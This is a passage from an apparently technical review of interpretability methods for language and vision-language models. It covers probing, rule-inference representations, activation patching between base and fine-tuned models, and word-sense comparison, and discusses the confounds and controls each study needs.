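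At layer 0, the attention pattern may not matter, because in the paper's notation this is the input to the first layer, before attention has moved anything between image and text. Swapping one noun would then change only that noun's own vector, and averaging would dilute the change, so the probe was almost certain not to respond. Bhardwaj and colleagues correctly conclude that this probe probably relies on vision alone, but the result would be poor evidence that the model ignores the instruction.

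A second probe was trained at layer 10 on both original and swapped instructions, with every swapped example labelled as no progress. Its *R*² on ordinary examples was only 0.33, but it now responded to the instruction. Its output stayed near 1 after a swap and fell as usual without one.

A prefix or wording effect could explain this, since the average still includes the swapped noun. The results by layer are good evidence against that explanation. The noun's vector is already part of the average at layer 0, yet probes trained in the same way showed almost no sensitivity to the swap until layers 5 and 6. A probe that only recognised certain nouns should have had some success earlier, so the model has probably begun to combine the instruction with the scene by those layers. This is not conclusive because middle layers might also make the noun easier to read from an average. Running the equality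 check on the image tokens, and then averaging image and instruction tokens separately, would show where the difference lies.

The study also tested behaviour in a fruit-selection task. When the researchers changed which object the instruction named, the robot still reached for the original one in all 10 episodes. When they kept the instruction and swapped the positions of two objects, it grasped the correct one in only 3 out of 18. A probe can thus detect a change of instruction that does not affect the robot's actions.

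Bhardwaj and colleagues anticipate this gap by separating three claims: that a probe can read a feature, that the probe's output changes correctly when the relevant input changes, and that editing the feature changes the model's actions. They report that their attempt to edit progress failed, but they tested only one direction at one layer.

### A rule that the model has to infer

In Zeng and Wang (2026), *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, the model receives no instruction describing the task. It reads a history of trials, one per line, such as "baf left $25". The correct response to each of four invented words is either "left" or "right", and responding correctly earns $25 or $5. From time to time a hidden rule changes without warning, reversing the correct response for every word. A model that recognises the change after one error can immediately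 respond correctly to the other words.

Zeng and Wang tested 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the change. They recorded hidden states at the last token before a new word and at the last token after it, where the model was about to respond.

The second position is both part of the content and the answer position, because nothing separates the word from the response. The evidence about the rule comes earlier in the prompt, so the contrast is not empty. An answer effect is the obvious concern, since for any one word the rule determines the correct response:

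| Word | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | left | right |
| teq | left | right |
| zir | right | left |
| dru | right | left |

The study's best safeguard is crossing the rule with the response. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the rules using two of the four words, tested it on the other two, and averaged the results over all six choices of training words.

Suppose the hidden states contained nothing but the coming response. A classifier trained on "baf" and "teq" would learn that "left" means rule 1, and would be wrong every time on "zir" and "dru". Training on "zir" and "dru" would fail in the same way. In the other four cases, the two training words call for opposite responses, so the response would be no guide to the rule and accuracy would be 50%. The average would be

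(0% + 0% + 4 × 50%) / 6 ≈ 33%.

The actual averages were 85.0% in sessions with inference and 75.4% in those without, so the classifier must have used something other than the response. The states recorded before each new word support this. A classifier could already identify the rule from them with about 90% accuracy, even though the required response depended on a word the model had not yet received.

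A prefix effect is harder to exclude. The recent trials before "baf" differ between the two rules, so the state might summarise those trials without representing a rule. Zeng and Wang acknowledge that this evidence remains in the text, and they rely more on the difference between sessions with and without inference. But larger models showed inference more often, and the rule was also easier to read from their states, so that difference might reflect model size instead. Comparing sessions within each model would control for size.

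Their training experiments start from the same base models and so avoid this problem. In one, they trained the models to make the direction between the two rules more consistent across responses and outcomes, without training them to predict the trial text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, which suggests that the geometry matters for behaviour. But the training signal also used the correct grouping of trials by rule, so the models may have learned more about the task than a more consistent geometry. Training on random groupings of the same trials would be a useful control.

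### Moving the question to test an explanation

Laubrock treats the order of the prompt as part of the experiment. The paper mainly compares a base model with the same model after further training, rather than a relevant feature with an irrelevant one. The two versions have different weights, so their states for the same text can differ even when the question comes last.

Both versions judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored the judgements with *d*′, a measure of how well they separate the two kinds of text. Zero means chance, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank them the wrong way round. To locate the effect of training, Laubrock swapped states between versions at selected positions. These are the results for the model Apertus on textbook summaries, with the question last, at layer 16 of 32:

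| Model receiving the states | No patch | Text states swapped | States after the text swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

The text states made almost no difference at this layer, while the states after the text were enough to transfer the effect. Laubrock repeated the test at 12 layers and found that in the lower layers of Apertus, the text states carried up to 46% of the difference in one direction and 64% in the other. Testing only one layer could have led to the conclusion that training did not change the text's encoding. In a second model, OLMo 2, the text states carried none of the difference.

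With the question first, the text states at layer 16 still carried only 3% to 22% of the difference. The few tokens after the text carried all of the difference in one of the four tests and 42% to 49% in the others. Laubrock warns that a small effect here does not mean the text states are unimportant. By layer 16, information from the original text states has already reached later tokens through the layers below, and the patch cannot remove it.

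Laubrock points out that the prompt with the question last still introduces the judgement before the text. Its opening sentence states that either a human or an AI wrote the text, so the model processes the text with the judgement already in context, and the prompt is not purely instruction-last. Readers can easily miss this when a paper describes only the position of the question.

A second task in the same study makes better use of the causal constraint. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Several base models did this badly, and fine-tuning improved them. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the statement into the base model reproduced much of the improvement. This could have meant that the fine-tuned model was better at processing the statement in light of the question.

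Laubrock therefore put the statement first, with only the label "Statement:" before it. The fine-tuned states still transferred 75% of the improvement at layer 12. Those states could not depend on a question that came later, so fine-tuning must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated statements in general.

The same method could test relevance directly. Within one version of the model, an experimenter could put either "Did a human or an AI write this?" or a question about the topic before the text, then swap the text states between the two prompts. If text states from the topic prompt made the authorship judgements worse, and states from paraphrases of the authorship question did not have the same effect, the model would seem to rely on an encoding shaped by relevance.

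### Comparing a word's meanings in a causal model

The toolkit by Marques and colleagues compares one word across subjects, such as "current" in articles about electricity, finance and geography. It uses no instruction, but the surrounding text plays a similar role, which is why the manual includes the warning, mentioned above, about words early in a sentence. The manual describes the method and reports no findings about any model.

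The toolkit measures how well the word's states separate by subject. If *a* is a state's average distance from others in the same subject and *b* is its average distance from those in another subject, its silhouette score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3, the score is 0.33. A score near zero means no separation.

The toolkit makes the causal limit more severe by keeping only the first occurrence of the word in each Wikipedia introduction it samples. This stops a long article from dominating the sample, but it also favours early positions. If "current" were the first word of every introduction, its states would be identical in all subjects, and the contrast would be empty even with no instruction involved. No causal model could separate those states, even if it distinguished the meanings well later in the text.

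The manual suggests a check at the input layer, where the word should have nearly the same vector in every subject. The check is useful because the search for the word ignores capitalisation. GPT-2, one of the supported models, has different tokens for "Current" and "current", so a difference in capitalisation between subjects could produce separation unrelated to meaning.

To compare models fairly, a user could record how many tokens come before each occurrence and match the subjects on that number. They could instead include each introduction twice and read the word in the second copy.
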